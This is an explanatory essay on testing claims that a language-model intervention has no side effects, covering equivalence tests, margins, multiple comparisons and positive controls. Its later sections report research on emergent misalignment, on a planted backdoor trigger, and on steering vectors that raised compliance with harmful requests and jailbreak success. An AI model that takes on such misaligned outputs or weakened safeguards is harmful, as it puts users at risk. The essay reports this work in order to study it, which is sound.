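# What evidence warrants a claim that a model intervention has no side effects

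## What does it mean to say that an intervention has no side effects?

An intervention is a deliberate change to a language model or its prompt, made to alter one behaviour. For example, a developer may want the model to give shorter answers or refuse fewer harmless requests. Developers who describe an intervention to users or colleagues tend to claim that the behaviour changed as planned and that nothing else did. The first claim is fairly easy to check. The second can mean several different things, and evidence that supports it under one meaning may provide little support under another.

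### Four kinds of intervention

The lightest intervention is a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places ahead of whatever the user types. It does not change the model itself. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 127 papers on conversational agents and found that 52% of the 342 agents in them relied on a single style word, such as "friendly" or "concise".

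Activation steering works inside the model while it runs. At each layer the model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations, and the developer adds a vector to that list. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, write the operation as

h′ = h + α · n̄ · v

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, v is a direction of length one, n̄ is the typical size of activations at that layer, and α is the strength, which can be large, small or negative. To find v for a given behaviour, they took about fifty pairs of prompts, in which one prompt expressed the behaviour and the other suppressed it, and averaged the difference in activations across the pairs.

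Weight editing rewrites some of the model's learned parameters, usually to change a stored fact. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, illustrate it with ROME, a method that alters a single layer, and an edit that changes where the model places the Louvre from Paris to Rome. Unlearning is similar but aims to remove a piece of knowledge or a skill. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples. It changes many weights or, in a variant called LoRA that needs less compute, trains a small set of extra ones.

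The question of side effects arises for prompting, steering, LoRA and full fine-tuning alike, and a developer cannot settle it by choosing a precise operation on the model's internals over a written instruction. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran all four kinds of intervention through the same tests on two small models, and found no steering method that moved the target further than the prompting baseline without also causing larger side effects overall.

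### What counts as a side effect

Suppose a developer runs a customer-support assistant on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Users complain that the answers are too long. The developer extracts a direction for concision and adds it at a fixed strength. The answers get shorter, and the developer wants to tell customers that nothing else changed.

*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a vector, a "concise" direction in a very small model. Raising its strength from −1 to +1 shortened the average answer by 7.7 words. In a model with 30 billion parameters, steering for the same trait reduced the average from 686 words to 491, though over only 16 samples.

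Three definitions fix what the developer is talking about. The target behaviour is the behaviour that the intervention is supposed to change, here concision. The unmodified model is the same model in the same deployment, without the intervention. A side effect is an unwanted change in any behaviour other than the target, measured against the unmodified model. (The vocabulary varies: Ong and colleagues call the steered behaviour the "source" and keep "target" for whatever else they measure.)

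The comparison with the unmodified model matters because some of a modified model's errors may have been there before the modification. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues asked edited models about facts neighbouring the one they had edited, and placed a statement of the edited fact before each question. After a ROME edit, a six-billion-parameter model preferred the right answer on only 33% of these prompts, but the unedited model managed only 63%. The edit therefore accounts for 30 points of the shortfall, and the rest reflects how hard the prompts were. For a system prompt, the equivalent baseline is the same prompt without the new line. Cho and colleagues used a baseline of this kind, a neutral version that named the topic of the conversation but left out the request for a style.

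The word "unwanted" is harder to define. Ong and colleagues avoid the difficulty by counting any effect on a behaviour other than the steered one as a side effect. Cho and colleagues keep "unintended" in their definition and concede that it is subjective, as the developer's own case shows. When Ong and colleagues steered a small model towards minimal answers, its tendency to give examples fell by 0.92 points on a four-point scale across the tested range of steering strengths. Its initiative, by which they mean volunteering suggestions the user did not ask for, fell by 0.90. A minimal answer volunteers nothing, so the loss of initiative is arguably the intended effect itself. It is less clear whether the loss of examples is too, since a short answer can still contain one.

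Expertise is an even less clear case. Cho and colleagues had a judge model compare answers from an assistant told to be concise with answers from a neutral version. It judged the concise answers more expert in only 25.6% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. They point out that an expert can be brief. Yet when they asked one model to be both concise and expert, its expertise recovered and its win rate for concision dropped from 81% to 48%, so the two qualities seem to conflict for that model. A developer has to decide which changes belong to the target before looking at the results, because afterwards it is too tempting to reclassify an awkward finding as intended.

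"No side effects" also means something different from "nothing else changed". Yang and colleagues found that some weak interventions improved scores on behaviours other than the target. If the developer welcomes such an improvement, something else has changed, but the change is not a side effect.

### Why the claim needs limits

Taken literally, "no side effects" means that for every behaviour b other than the target, every input x and every strength α of the intervention, the modified model does no worse on b than the unmodified one. A single exception refutes this. "Nothing else changed" is even easier to refute because it rules out change in either direction, and with steering an exception is almost certain. The added vector alters the activations that later layers take as input, so the next-token probabilities shift at least slightly on almost any prompt. In Ong and colleagues' results,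 even a random direction moved scores by about 0.007 points on a four-point scale.

No one would object to a change of 0.007 points, but it would still make the literal claim false. The developer therefore needs to set an equivalence margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter, before anyone sees the data. The margin is a judgement about what users need and is separate from the smallest change a test can detect, which depends on the test. In the study by Ong and colleagues, the smallest detectable effect was 0.10 to 0.12 points, so a developer who cared about shifts of 0.05 points could not rule them out from a clean result. The effects the study detected were common, but their median size was 0.20 to 0.25 points, so a developer who cared only about shifts of half a point or more could disregard most of them.

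The developer's claim should also be limited to a stated strength of the intervention, and that should be the strength customers get. In Yang and colleagues' tests, side effects generally grew with the intervention's strength, so finding none at a low strength does not rule them out at a higher one.

The third limit is the set of inputs tested. A behaviour appears only on inputs that elicit it, so testing an assistant on cooking questions will not show how it handles a furious customer. Ong and colleagues used six sets of prompts for this reason, including coding problems, emotional messages and borderline-harmful requests. Cho and colleagues found stronger side effects in everyday conversation than in task-oriented requests. Yang and colleagues compared 13 methods on one model, and 11 of them reduced relevance to the user's instruction more on prompts in four other languages than on English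 prompts.

### General, control and robust specificity

Researchers who work on steering and editing often discuss all this as specificity, the extent to which an intervention alters only what it should. Its counterpart is efficacy, the extent to which the target behaviour changes. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) divide specificity into three kinds, which the developer can use to choose behaviours and inputs.

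General specificity means that an intervention preserves fluency and abilities unrelated to the target. Control specificity means that it preserves closely related behaviours that should not change. Robust specificity means that it still preserves those related behaviours when the inputs are changed, including adversarially.

Their main example is overrefusal, the habit some models have of turning down harmless requests, such as one for help with making a realistic prop knife for a play. The target is compliance with harmless requests of that sort. To test general specificity, Goyal and Daumé measured fluency and scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. For control specificity they checked that the model still refused requests that really were harmful. For robust specificity they put jailbreaks (text written to talk a model out of its safeguards) in front of the same harmful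 requests. In every case the quantity of interest is a difference

Δ = m(M′) − m(M)

where m is the measure in question, M′ the steered model and M the unsteered one. The distinction has practical weight, because the methods they tested mostly passed on the first two kinds and failed on the third. It also exposes a gap in earlier practice. Of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks that they reviewed, eight came with some test of general specificity, two with a test of control specificity, and none with a test of robust specificity.

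For the concise assistant, general specificity would cover things like grammar and correct arithmetic on a bill. The control list takes more thought because it consists of whatever a shorter answer might leave out, such as the warning to unplug the machine first, the sentence about what to do if the fix fails, or the handover to a human agent when the problem calls for one. Robust specificity would cover whether the same warnings and handovers still appear when a customer pastes in ten pages of error logs, writes in Portuguese, or tries to trick the assistant into approving a refund. These three kinds of specificity help the developer decide where to look for side effects, but they don't settle what kind of claim the developer may make afterwards.

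### Three readings of the claim

"No side effects" can be shorthand for at least three claims. A modest claim may be enough for a release note, while a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use) may need a much stronger one.

The battery claim is the most modest. A test battery is a fixed list of behaviours, prompts and scoring rules on which the developer compares the modified and unmodified models, and the battery claim is that this comparison turned up no side effect. The developer might write:

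> We tested the concise assistant, with the intervention at the strength we ship, on the 30 behaviours and 2,000 prompts in the attached list. Using the attached scoring rules, we found no behaviour on which it was more than 0.2 points worse than the unmodified assistant.

The claim covers only the behaviours on the list. To refute it, someone has to run the list again and find a behaviour on it that is worse by more than the margin. A failure on anything else, however serious, does not refute it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case very close to the developer's. To make its coding assistant less wordy, the company added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of its messages. It shipped the change on 16 April 2026, after several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions in the evaluations it ran. One evaluation in a broader set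 later showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the line on 20 April. The original finding was still correct for the original evaluations, but it did not justify concluding that the change had no side effects at all.

The rate claim reaches beyond the prompts that anyone has tried. It states that side effects occur in at most a given share of responses, under a stated distribution (the specified population of inputs from which the developer samples test prompts) and at a stated confidence:

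> We are 95% confident that the concision vector causes a side effect, as defined in the attached rules, in at most 1 in 200 responses to customer messages like those we received in September.

This reading needs a rule that classifies each response as showing a side effect or not. A missing safety warning can be classified this way, but an average drop of 0.2 points in friendliness cannot. Writing the rule still takes some care, because most assistants choose their words partly at random, and the unmodified assistant will also sometimes leave out a warning.

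A fresh random sample from the same population counts against a rate claim if it contains far more side effects than the claim allows. One bad response does not refute the claim, since it allows for a few. If the true rate were 1 in 200, a sample of 1,000 messages would contain about five side effects on average, and fewer than one in a million such samples would contain twenty or more. A developer who saw twenty should give up the claim. Many failures among Portuguese-speaking customers who first arrived in October would not refute it, because September's messages did not include any from them.

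The mechanistic claim rests on how the intervention or the model works, and asserts that side effects are impossible, or confined within some limit, for that reason. One version for the concise assistant runs:

> The vector changes only how the model sets the length of its answer, because no computation used for any other behaviour responds to the vector's direction.

A weaker claim is that any side effects are limited to certain uses of the model. For example, if the software adds the vector only in support chats, answers everywhere else come from the unmodified model. This is easy to verify by reading the code, but the code doesn't show whether the vector has side effects within support chats.

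This claim is conditional. If the premises about the mechanism hold, then no input in the domain produces a side effect, and the domain includes inputs that nobody has thought of yet. People usually take "nothing else changed" to mean this. It is also the easiest reading to refute, because it is false if even one input in the domain reliably produces a side effect. Someone can also show that a premise is false, for instance because some other behaviour does depend on the direction. That removes the reason for believing the claim, but it doesn't show that any customer has been harmed yet.

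Suppose a customer asks in September how to clean a heating element, and on repeated runs the concise assistant leaves out the warning to unplug the appliance, which the unmodified assistant always gives. This omission makes the first mechanistic statement false. It adds one event to the count for the rate claim, which may well still be true. The battery claim still holds unless that question is on the list.

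## When is "no difference found" evidence that nothing changed?

Suppose the developer asks the concise assistant and the unmodified one the same 1,000 customer questions and marks each answer right or wrong. The concise assistant gets slightly fewer right, but a standard statistical test finds no significant difference. Whether the developer can claim that accuracy did not change depends on how large a change the test could have missed.

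### Why a non-significant result is not enough

A significance test starts from the null hypothesis that the two models are equally accurate. Its p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis is true. Krishnamachari (2026) explains in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* that a small p-value is evidence against equality, but a large one is not evidence for it. Equal models usually produce a large p-value, but so do unequal models when the test is too small to detect the difference.

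Medical statisticians have complained for decades about non-significant results being read as evidence of no effect. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, considered this misreading a far greater problem than significant results that are too small to matter. Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, describe a trial whose investigators concluded that removing the adenoids does not prevent further ear infections, although the trial's 95% confidence interval included an 18-point reduction in risk.

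A developer who tests 100 questions could wrongly conclude from a zero difference that nothing changed. If the concise assistant got three more questions wrong but also corrected three earlier errors, the difference would be zero, but the 90% confidence interval would run from about −4 to +4 points. Smaller tests are also less likely to find a significant difference, so a developer who relied on significance would have a better chance of appearing to have caused no side effects by testing fewer questions.

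In a very large test, even an effect far too small to matter can be statistically significant. Ferrara (2026) notes this problem in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, where he altered the internal activations of language models and asked the models whether anything had changed, using more than 11,000 paired trials.

### Testing for equivalence

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The null hypothesis becomes that the change is at least as large as the equivalence margin, and the developer needs evidence against that. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests, known as TOST. If μ is the true average change and Δ the margin, the two hypotheses to reject are

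μ ≤ −Δ (the modified model is worse by at least the margin)

μ ≥ +Δ (the modified model is better by at least the margin)

The developer tests each null hypothesis at the 5% level and claims equivalence only if the data reject both. The p-value for the whole procedure is the larger of the two, and *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reports it this way. Equivalently, the developer can check whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% in one tail. Krishnamachari recommends a 95% interval, which is stricter.

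Non-inferiority testing uses only the test against a drop, so the lower end of the interval must be above −Δ but the upper end can be anywhere. This is often enough to claim no side effects, because that claim allows welcome improvements. Claiming that "nothing else changed" requires both tests, as does any claim about a behaviour that can go wrong in either direction, such as an assistant refusing too many or too few requests.

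In the developer's test, the concise assistant lost 30 answers that the unmodified one had right, and gained 26 that it had wrong. Score each question −1 for a loss, +1 for a gain and 0 if nothing changed. Then

average change = (26 − 30) / 1,000 = −0.004, or −0.4 points

standard error = √[(56/1,000 − 0.004²) / 1,000] ≈ 0.0075, or 0.75 points

The 90% interval is −0.4 ± 1.645 × 0.75, or about −1.6 to +0.8 points, which fits inside a margin of 2 points but not a margin of 1. The test against a 2-point drop gives a p-value of about 0.02, and the test against a 1-point drop gives about 0.21. An ordinary significance test gives about 0.6, from which the developer can't tell which margin the data support.

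The developer could have known in advance that this test was too small for a 1-point margin. With 56 changed answers, the interval is about 2.5 points wide, so it can't fit between −1 and +1 wherever it is centred. Halving the margin quadruples the required sample. At the same rate of changed answers, and with no true change in the average, the developer would need about 1,500 questions for a 90% chance of passing at 2 points, and about 6,000 at 1 point.

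These figures depend on a paired comparison, in which both assistants answer the same questions and the developer analyses the difference on each one. Most questions are easy for both assistants or hard for both, and those add nothing to the standard error. If each assistant had instead answered a different set of 1,000 questions and got about 80% right, the standard error would be 1.8 points and the interval would run from −3.3 to +2.5, too wide even for the 2-point margin. Matching the paired test's precision would take about 5,700 questions for each assistant.

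The pairs also have to be independent of each other. If the developer asks each of 1,000 questions ten times, the sample size is still 1,000, because ten answers to one question tend to succeed or fail together. Counting them as independent, an error Krishnamachari calls pseudoreplication, can make an interval far too narrow. Averaging the ten answers to each question before comparing avoids this. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) has a related problem, because its equivalence test uses three runs of a model set to always choose its most likely word. The paper acknowledges that the runs are not independent samples and that a paired test on the 5,000 individual questions would be stronger.

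An interval covers only the kinds of variation that the test includes. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) ran paired equivalence tests on 635 rules with one output per rule, and notes that its intervals don't cover variation from rewording the prompts. The formula above also fails when no answer changes, because it gives a standard error of zero. The developer then needs a bound designed for events that never occurred in the sample.

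### When answers change but the average does not

The average in the example fell by 0.4 points, but 56 answers (5.6%) changed from right to wrong or the reverse. The equivalence test covers only the average, so a model can pass it with any number of such changes as long as they roughly cancel out.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called these changes flips and found them throughout compressed models. Developers had been compressing models by storing their weights at lower precision, and judging the result by its accuracy on standard tests. On seven such tests, six compression schemes changed accuracy by 2% or less, but all except the mildest flipped a substantial share of answers, up to 13.6%. The count excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised it by 20 to 40% on multiple-choice tests.

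Wrong answers that become right can roughly offset right answers that become wrong, even though each question has several wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the model's confidence, measured as the gap in probability between its best and second-best options. On one general-knowledge test, the gap for a 70-billion-parameter model averaged 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so wrong answers are easier to change. Under one four-bit scheme, 13.2% of that model's wrong answers changed, against 5.0% of its right ones, and at least about a third of the changed wrong answers could be expected to become right.

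The flips appeared to matter in open-ended use. When GPT-4 graded the compressed models on 80 two-turn conversations, the models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, but later work has also found flips. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with their originals and measured how often the most likely next token changed. That share was close to the total variation between the two models, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their next-token probabilities, with a median ratio of 1.05. So if a developer publishes the total variation, a reader can estimate what share of token choices changed, though a changed token doesn't necessarily make an answer wrong.

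In these results, compression behaves much like random noise, pushing close decisions towards the runner-up about as often as away from it. A steering vector pushes in a direction chosen for its effect, so there is less reason to expect its gains and losses to cancel. Even if they do, the developer should look at what the lost answers have in common, because thirty losses on refunds are a different matter from thirty scattered over every topic.

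Some flips would have happened anyway because the assistant's choice of words is partly random, and running the unmodified assistant a second time shows how many. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that applies this to compression, counting only the flips beyond those caused by a restart, a different serving engine or a different batch of requests. If two runs of the unmodified assistant disagreed on 40 of the 1,000 questions, the vector would account for roughly 16 of the 56 flips.

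### Where the margin comes from

The most defensible margins start from the harm that users can tolerate. Gondara, Simkin and Devji (2024), in *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting*, audited models that sort pathology reports for the cancer registry of British Columbia. They decided that the models could differ from human experts by up to 2 percentage points. Assuming that the experts were right 98% of the time, they calculated that they needed 1,506 reports. (They also say that equivalence trials typically need smaller samples than trials meant to show superiority. That isn't true in general. By their own formula, a 1-point margin would have required four times as many reports.)

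If the experts err on 2% of reports, a two-point margin would let a model err on almost 4%, nearly twice as often. Converting a margin into a number of errors makes it easier to judge before settling on it. For a concise assistant that handles 100,000 questions a month, two points means up to 2,000 more wrong answers each month. The developer might accept that for questions about opening hours, but would want a far smaller margin for omitted safety warnings, and a far larger test to support it.

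Another approach is to choose the margin by comparing it with some other difference. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set 5 points as the margin for treating eight top-scoring models as equivalent, because the next tier of models was 30 to 48 points away. It also reports results at 3 and 7 points. A margin chosen this way is reasonable for someone choosing between models, but it is little help in judging harm, because a loss of 5 points could hurt users however far behind the other models are.

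A margin fixed in advance can still be large. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) set a margin of 10 points for comparing the same kinds of puzzle in English and Korean. One model scored 49.5% in English and 44.5% in Korean, and the two languages still counted as equivalent. A margin chosen after seeing the results is worse, which is why *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation interventions in models that use software tools, calls its own 7-point check exploratory.

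Developers can also base the margin on ordinary variation. The argument is that users who already tolerate the differences between two training runs or two routine updates can tolerate a change of the same size from an intervention. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) shows how much the result can depend on the margin. It compared designs for models that route each token to a few of many subnetworks, and measured their loss, the average error in predicting the next token. Changing only the random seed shifted the loss by 0.013 in one design and by 0.003 in another. Five of ten pairs of designs passed as equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten passed with a margin of 0.03.

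Setting the margin by ordinary variation between seeds has two weaknesses. It allows a noisy model a wider margin than a stable one, which rewards noise. Differences between seeds also go up as often as down, whereas a loss caused by a steering vector recurs for as long as the vector is in place. Ordinary variation is still a sensible minimum for the margin, because nobody can expect an intervention to disturb a model less than a change of seed does, but the maximum has to come from what users can tolerate.

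### Reporting the tightest margin

If nobody can defend a particular margin, the developer can turn the calculation around and report the smallest one at which the data would have passed. Ferrara did this in the introspection study. He measured how often a model's report gave a higher score to a run with altered activations than to a run without, counting ties as half, so that 0.5 means guessing. The models averaged 0.5007. The smallest margin at which both one-sided tests reject is

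δ = (estimate − 0.5) + 1.645 × standard error

which came to less than 0.15 percentage points over 11,216 paired trials. For the concise assistant, the corresponding figure is 0.4 + 1.23, so the developer could report that accuracy changed by less than 1.7 points, at 95% confidence.

This bound is more informative than the word "equivalent", but it doesn't show whether the change is acceptable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls its own figures of this kind "exclusion bounds" for that reason. One of its replications, with a sample of 33, found no significant difference but could exclude only effects of 0.427 standard deviations or more, and the paper treats that result as inconclusive.

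Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that such bounds should replace fixed-margin tests altogether. A fixed-margin test is ideal only for a reader whose decision depends on whether the change is above or below that exact margin, and different readers usually need different margins. For example, a bank that uses the concise assistant for account queries will tolerate fewer errors than a shop that uses it for opening hours. If both know with 95% confidence that the drop is below 1.7 points, each can calculate, with the same confidence, the most it stands to lose.

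Koobs and Koning report two objections to the proposal. Campbell and Gustafson argue that a margin derived from the data passes its own test by construction, and Ng argues that an identical repeat of the study would fail at that margin about half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that the margin is an upper confidence limit, guaranteed to lie above the true effect in at least 95% of studies, so nobody needs to treat it as a hypothesis that passed a test. Their reply seems right to me about the bound, but it doesn't justify a claim of equivalence.

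The developer still has to fix the confidence level in advance. At 90% confidence the bound would shrink from 1.7 to 1.4 points, but a developer who switched levels after seeing both figures would lose the guarantee. Koobs and Koning avoid this requirement by using e-values. An e-value measures evidence against a hypothesis. It is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, so a value of 20 is strong evidence against it. For each possible margin, the developer computes an e-value against the hypothesis that the change is at least that large. The bound at level α is the smallest margin whose e-value reaches 1/α. These bounds form a curve that readers can inspect before choosing a level, with a guarantee that holds on average over their choices. At any single level, the bound is usually wider than one from a method designed for that level.

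### When there are many behaviours

A test battery may cover 20 or 30 behaviours. The usual advice about running multiple tests can mislead a developer who wants to show that nothing changed. If nothing has changed, 20 independent significance tests at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average, as Krishnamachari notes, and the chance of at least one is 64%. Researchers therefore demand stronger evidence from each test. The simplest correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests uses a level of 0.25%.

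Correcting for multiple tests reduces the risk of false discoveries, but it also makes it easier to claim that an intervention has no side effects. With the standard error of 0.75 points from the example, a single uncorrected test flags any drop of more than about 1.5 points. After correction for 20 tests, it flags only drops of more than about 2.3 points. A 2-point loss would then be reported as "no significant difference", and adding more behaviours to the battery would hide even larger losses.

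A developer who wants to claim that every behaviour stayed within its margin can run each equivalence test at the ordinary 5% level, without correcting for the number of tests. The developer makes the claim only if every test passes. If one behaviour, such as handing difficult cases to a human, has in fact worsened by more than its margin, its test will pass at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other tests to pass too can only make a false claim less likely. Statisticians call this the intersection-union principle, and it is also why the two one-sided tests in TOST can each use the full 5%.

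If every test must pass, a claim that nothing changed will often fail even if it is true. When nothing has changed and each of 20 independent tests has a 90% chance of passing, all 20 pass only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Scores on related behaviours tend to move together, which raises that chance somewhat. For a 90% chance of passing all 20 independent tests, each one must pass about 99.5% of the time. With a 2-point margin and the rate of flips in the example, that requires about 2,750 questions per behaviour instead of 1,500.

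A developer who can't do this may instead list the behaviours that passed and make no general claim about the rest. The developer then needs to correct for multiple comparisons, because each item on the list is a separate claim that could be false. *PRISM* makes five equivalence claims and uses 98% intervals instead of 90% ones to keep the chance of any false claim at or below 5%.

### Showing that the test could have found something

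An equivalence test protects against small samples, because a small sample gives a wide interval, but it does not protect against a measurement that cannot detect the effect. If the developer's scoring program marks every answer as containing a safety warning, the two assistants will get identical scores and the interval will be very narrow, even if one assistant gives fewer warnings than the other.

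Drug regulators deal with this problem by requiring a positive control, a known effect that the study has to detect. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, the time on an electrocardiogram from the start of a heartbeat's main spike to the end of the wave after it. A longer interval can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm and sudden death. ICH, a body that harmonises drug rules across countries, set out a study to test new drugs for this effect, usually in healthy volunteers, in its E14 guideline, *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005). According to Darpo's *The thorough QT/QTc study* (2010), this type of study quickly became a standard part of drug development.

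The study compares the drug with a placebo at several times after the dose. It counts as negative if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the average difference is below 10 milliseconds at every time. This is a non-inferiority test. The limit is 10 milliseconds because, in experience so far, drugs that lengthen the QT interval by about 5 milliseconds or less do not appear to cause the dangerous rhythm, and an upper bound below 10 gives reasonable assurance that the true average effect is no more than about 5.

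Some volunteers also receive a reference drug known to lengthen the QT interval by about 5 milliseconds. If the study misses that effect, its negative result for the new drug is weak evidence. FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, explains how to judge the reference drug's result. The study must show that the reference drug has an effect above zero, and that it could have detected an effect of about 5 milliseconds. If the reference drug's effect is much larger than that, detecting it doesn't establish the second point. The measured effect should also be close to the drug's usual one, because an underestimate suggests that the study isn't picking up effects in full.

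Controls in language-model research do not always meet that standard. Ferrara fine-tuned a model to report altered activations, and it classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs correctly. This rules out a broken pipeline, but it does not show that the test could detect effects as small as the 0.15 percentage points in the claim. The mixture-of-experts study has a control of a more suitable size. One routing design differed from the best of the others by 0.033 in loss, just outside the margin of 0.03, with a 90% interval of 0.025 to 0.041. The test could therefore distinguish a difference close to the margin from no difference.

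The developer can build this kind of control with little effort by taking a fresh set of answers from the unmodified assistant, deleting the safety warning from 2% of them, and mixing those back in with the rest before scoring. The scoring should show a drop of about 2 points. If it shows a drop of only half a point, the clean result for the concise assistant is unreliable, however many questions were used. Training a model to have a planted fault is a more demanding version of the same check.

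FDA also allows a study to omit a separate positive control if it includes doses well above normal, commonly enough to give twice the highest exposure expected in patients. The equivalent for steering is to repeat the battery at twice the strength customers get. Side effects generally grew with strength in Yang and colleagues' tests, so an effect that is hard to see at the shipped strength should be easier to see at double. FDA requires the recording and analysis to be as good as in a dedicated study, and this matters for steering too, because a scoring program that cannot detect a missing warning will also miss it at double strength.

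## What can a clean set of tests miss?

Suppose the concise assistant passes every test in its battery. Every behaviour stays within its margin, the samples are large enough, and the scoring program detects the missing safety warnings when the developer deletes some as a positive control. The developer can then make the battery claim with confidence. Customers may still encounter a side effect, because the battery covers only some behaviours and prompts, scores answers in only one way, and tests only certain strengths of the vector.

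### Behaviours that nobody listed

How clean an intervention looks can depend heavily on which behaviours are on the list. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three open-weight models of two to eight billion parameters. They used five steering methods and five aims: removing refusals, reducing two kinds of hallucination, and reducing two kinds of social bias. They then measured everything else on a collection of 18 datasets, and summarised the changes in a quantity they call entanglement:

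entanglement = √[ (1/n) · Σ (steered score − original score)² ]

The sum runs over the n datasets outside the steered behaviour. Squaring the differences means that improvements count as much as losses.

On reasoning tests, average entanglement stayed below 2% whatever the steering was meant to change. It was much higher for moral and political judgement and for social behaviours, such as flattering users or keeping them talking. In these areas it exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and reached about 5% in the other two models. The worst loss on a social behaviour was 76%. A developer who tested only exam questions could fairly have reported that steering barely changed exam performance, but that result would have been no evidence about how the assistant treats customers.

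A clean result for one model also does not carry over to another. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. Side effects can also differ between methods applied to the same model. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B against unsupported claims, one method also reduced contradictions of the supplied text, while another increased them. Side effects were more consistent across three sizes of Qwen model, where social behaviours were always the most sensitive to removing refusals.

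Fine-tuning can change behaviour that has no obvious connection with its target. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should rule over humans. A developer testing a coding model would have had little reason to ask about that. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in models as small as half a billion parameters by training them on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. The training data was harmful in all these cases, so the results don't imply that training on short, accurate answers would have the same effect.

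*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that an intervention built from harmless data can also weaken safety. The paper describes two vectors. One was built to make models more compliant, using 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusal and a helpful reply. The other was built to make models answer in JSON, a format for structured data. The compliance vector reduced Gemma-7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised Llama-2-7B's share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%.

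They then gave the models 400 harmful requests. Llama-3-8B complied with 2% of them before steering and 38.5% under the compliance vector, which had only reduced its refusals of harmless requests from 2% to zero. This increase is unsurprising, since the vector pushes against refusal in general. Under the JSON vector, Llama-2-7B's compliance with harmful requests rose from zero to 11.5%. This result is more worrying for the developer of a concise assistant, because file format, like answer length, has little to do with safety. The tests on harmless requests and valid JSON showed that the vectors had their intended effects, but it would have been wrong to conclude from them that the models were safe to deploy.

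Steering also made the models easier to jailbreak. Under one automated attack, the success rate against Llama-2-7B was 77% without steering, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. The success rate rose less under two other attacks, but Xiong and colleagues ran those on only 50 requests, so a rise from 10% to 14% means two more successes.

A careful developer would add harmful requests to the tests. Goyal and Daumé did this in the overrefusal study described earlier, and most of their steered models passed. They used five methods on four models, and used refusals of harmful requests to help derive the vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, the safety score on plain harmful requests was 97% before steering, and four of the five methods changed it by 4 points or less. The exceptions included a 10-point drop with the fifth method and, in another model, a method that almost halved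 the score on a general knowledge test.

When harmful requests were preceded by jailbreak texts, Llama-3.1-8B's safety score was 55% before steering and between 25% and 36% afterwards. Safety scores fell by 5 to 30 points across all twenty combinations of method and model. The 2,500 test prompts pair just 25 jailbreak texts with 100 requests, so they provide less independent evidence than 2,500 unrelated prompts would.

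The result on plain requests was also easier to achieve than it looks, because Goyal and Daumé had already tuned the intervention to pass that check. They chose each vector's strength and position to maximise the gap between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones, on prompts much like those in the test. The result supported the claim that the model still refused plain harmful requests, but not the broader claim that its safeguards were intact.

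Goyal and Daumé trace the failure to how the models represent jailbreaks. The activations for a harmful request with a jailbreak in front of it are close to those for a harmless request, so a vector that makes the model comply with harmless requests also acts on the jailbroken ones. In the published version of the study, they report the same lack of robustness when they steer models against answers that are unfaithful to a supplied text. Resistance to jailbreaks needs its own test in the battery, whether it is considered a separate behaviour or the same behaviour on harder prompts.

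### Prompts unlike the ones tested

Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. The model gave misaligned answers to their other questions when the trigger was present, but almost never without it. Testing it on any number of ordinary prompts would have produced a clean result, because none of them would have contained the trigger.

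The researchers planted that trigger on purpose, but an edit can create a similar one by accident, because mentioning the edited fact can bring out side effects on other facts. The 2023 test by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, described earlier, was a harder version of CounterFact, the standard benchmark at the time. CounterFact contained 21,919 false statements to write into a model, each with questions about neighbouring facts that should stay the same. For example, after an edit to one French speaker's mother tongue, the model might have to complete a sentence about Montesquieu's.

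The results below show how often a six-billion-parameter model ranked the correct answer about a neighbouring fact above the answer the edit had introduced.

| Model | Standard questions | Edited fact stated first |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
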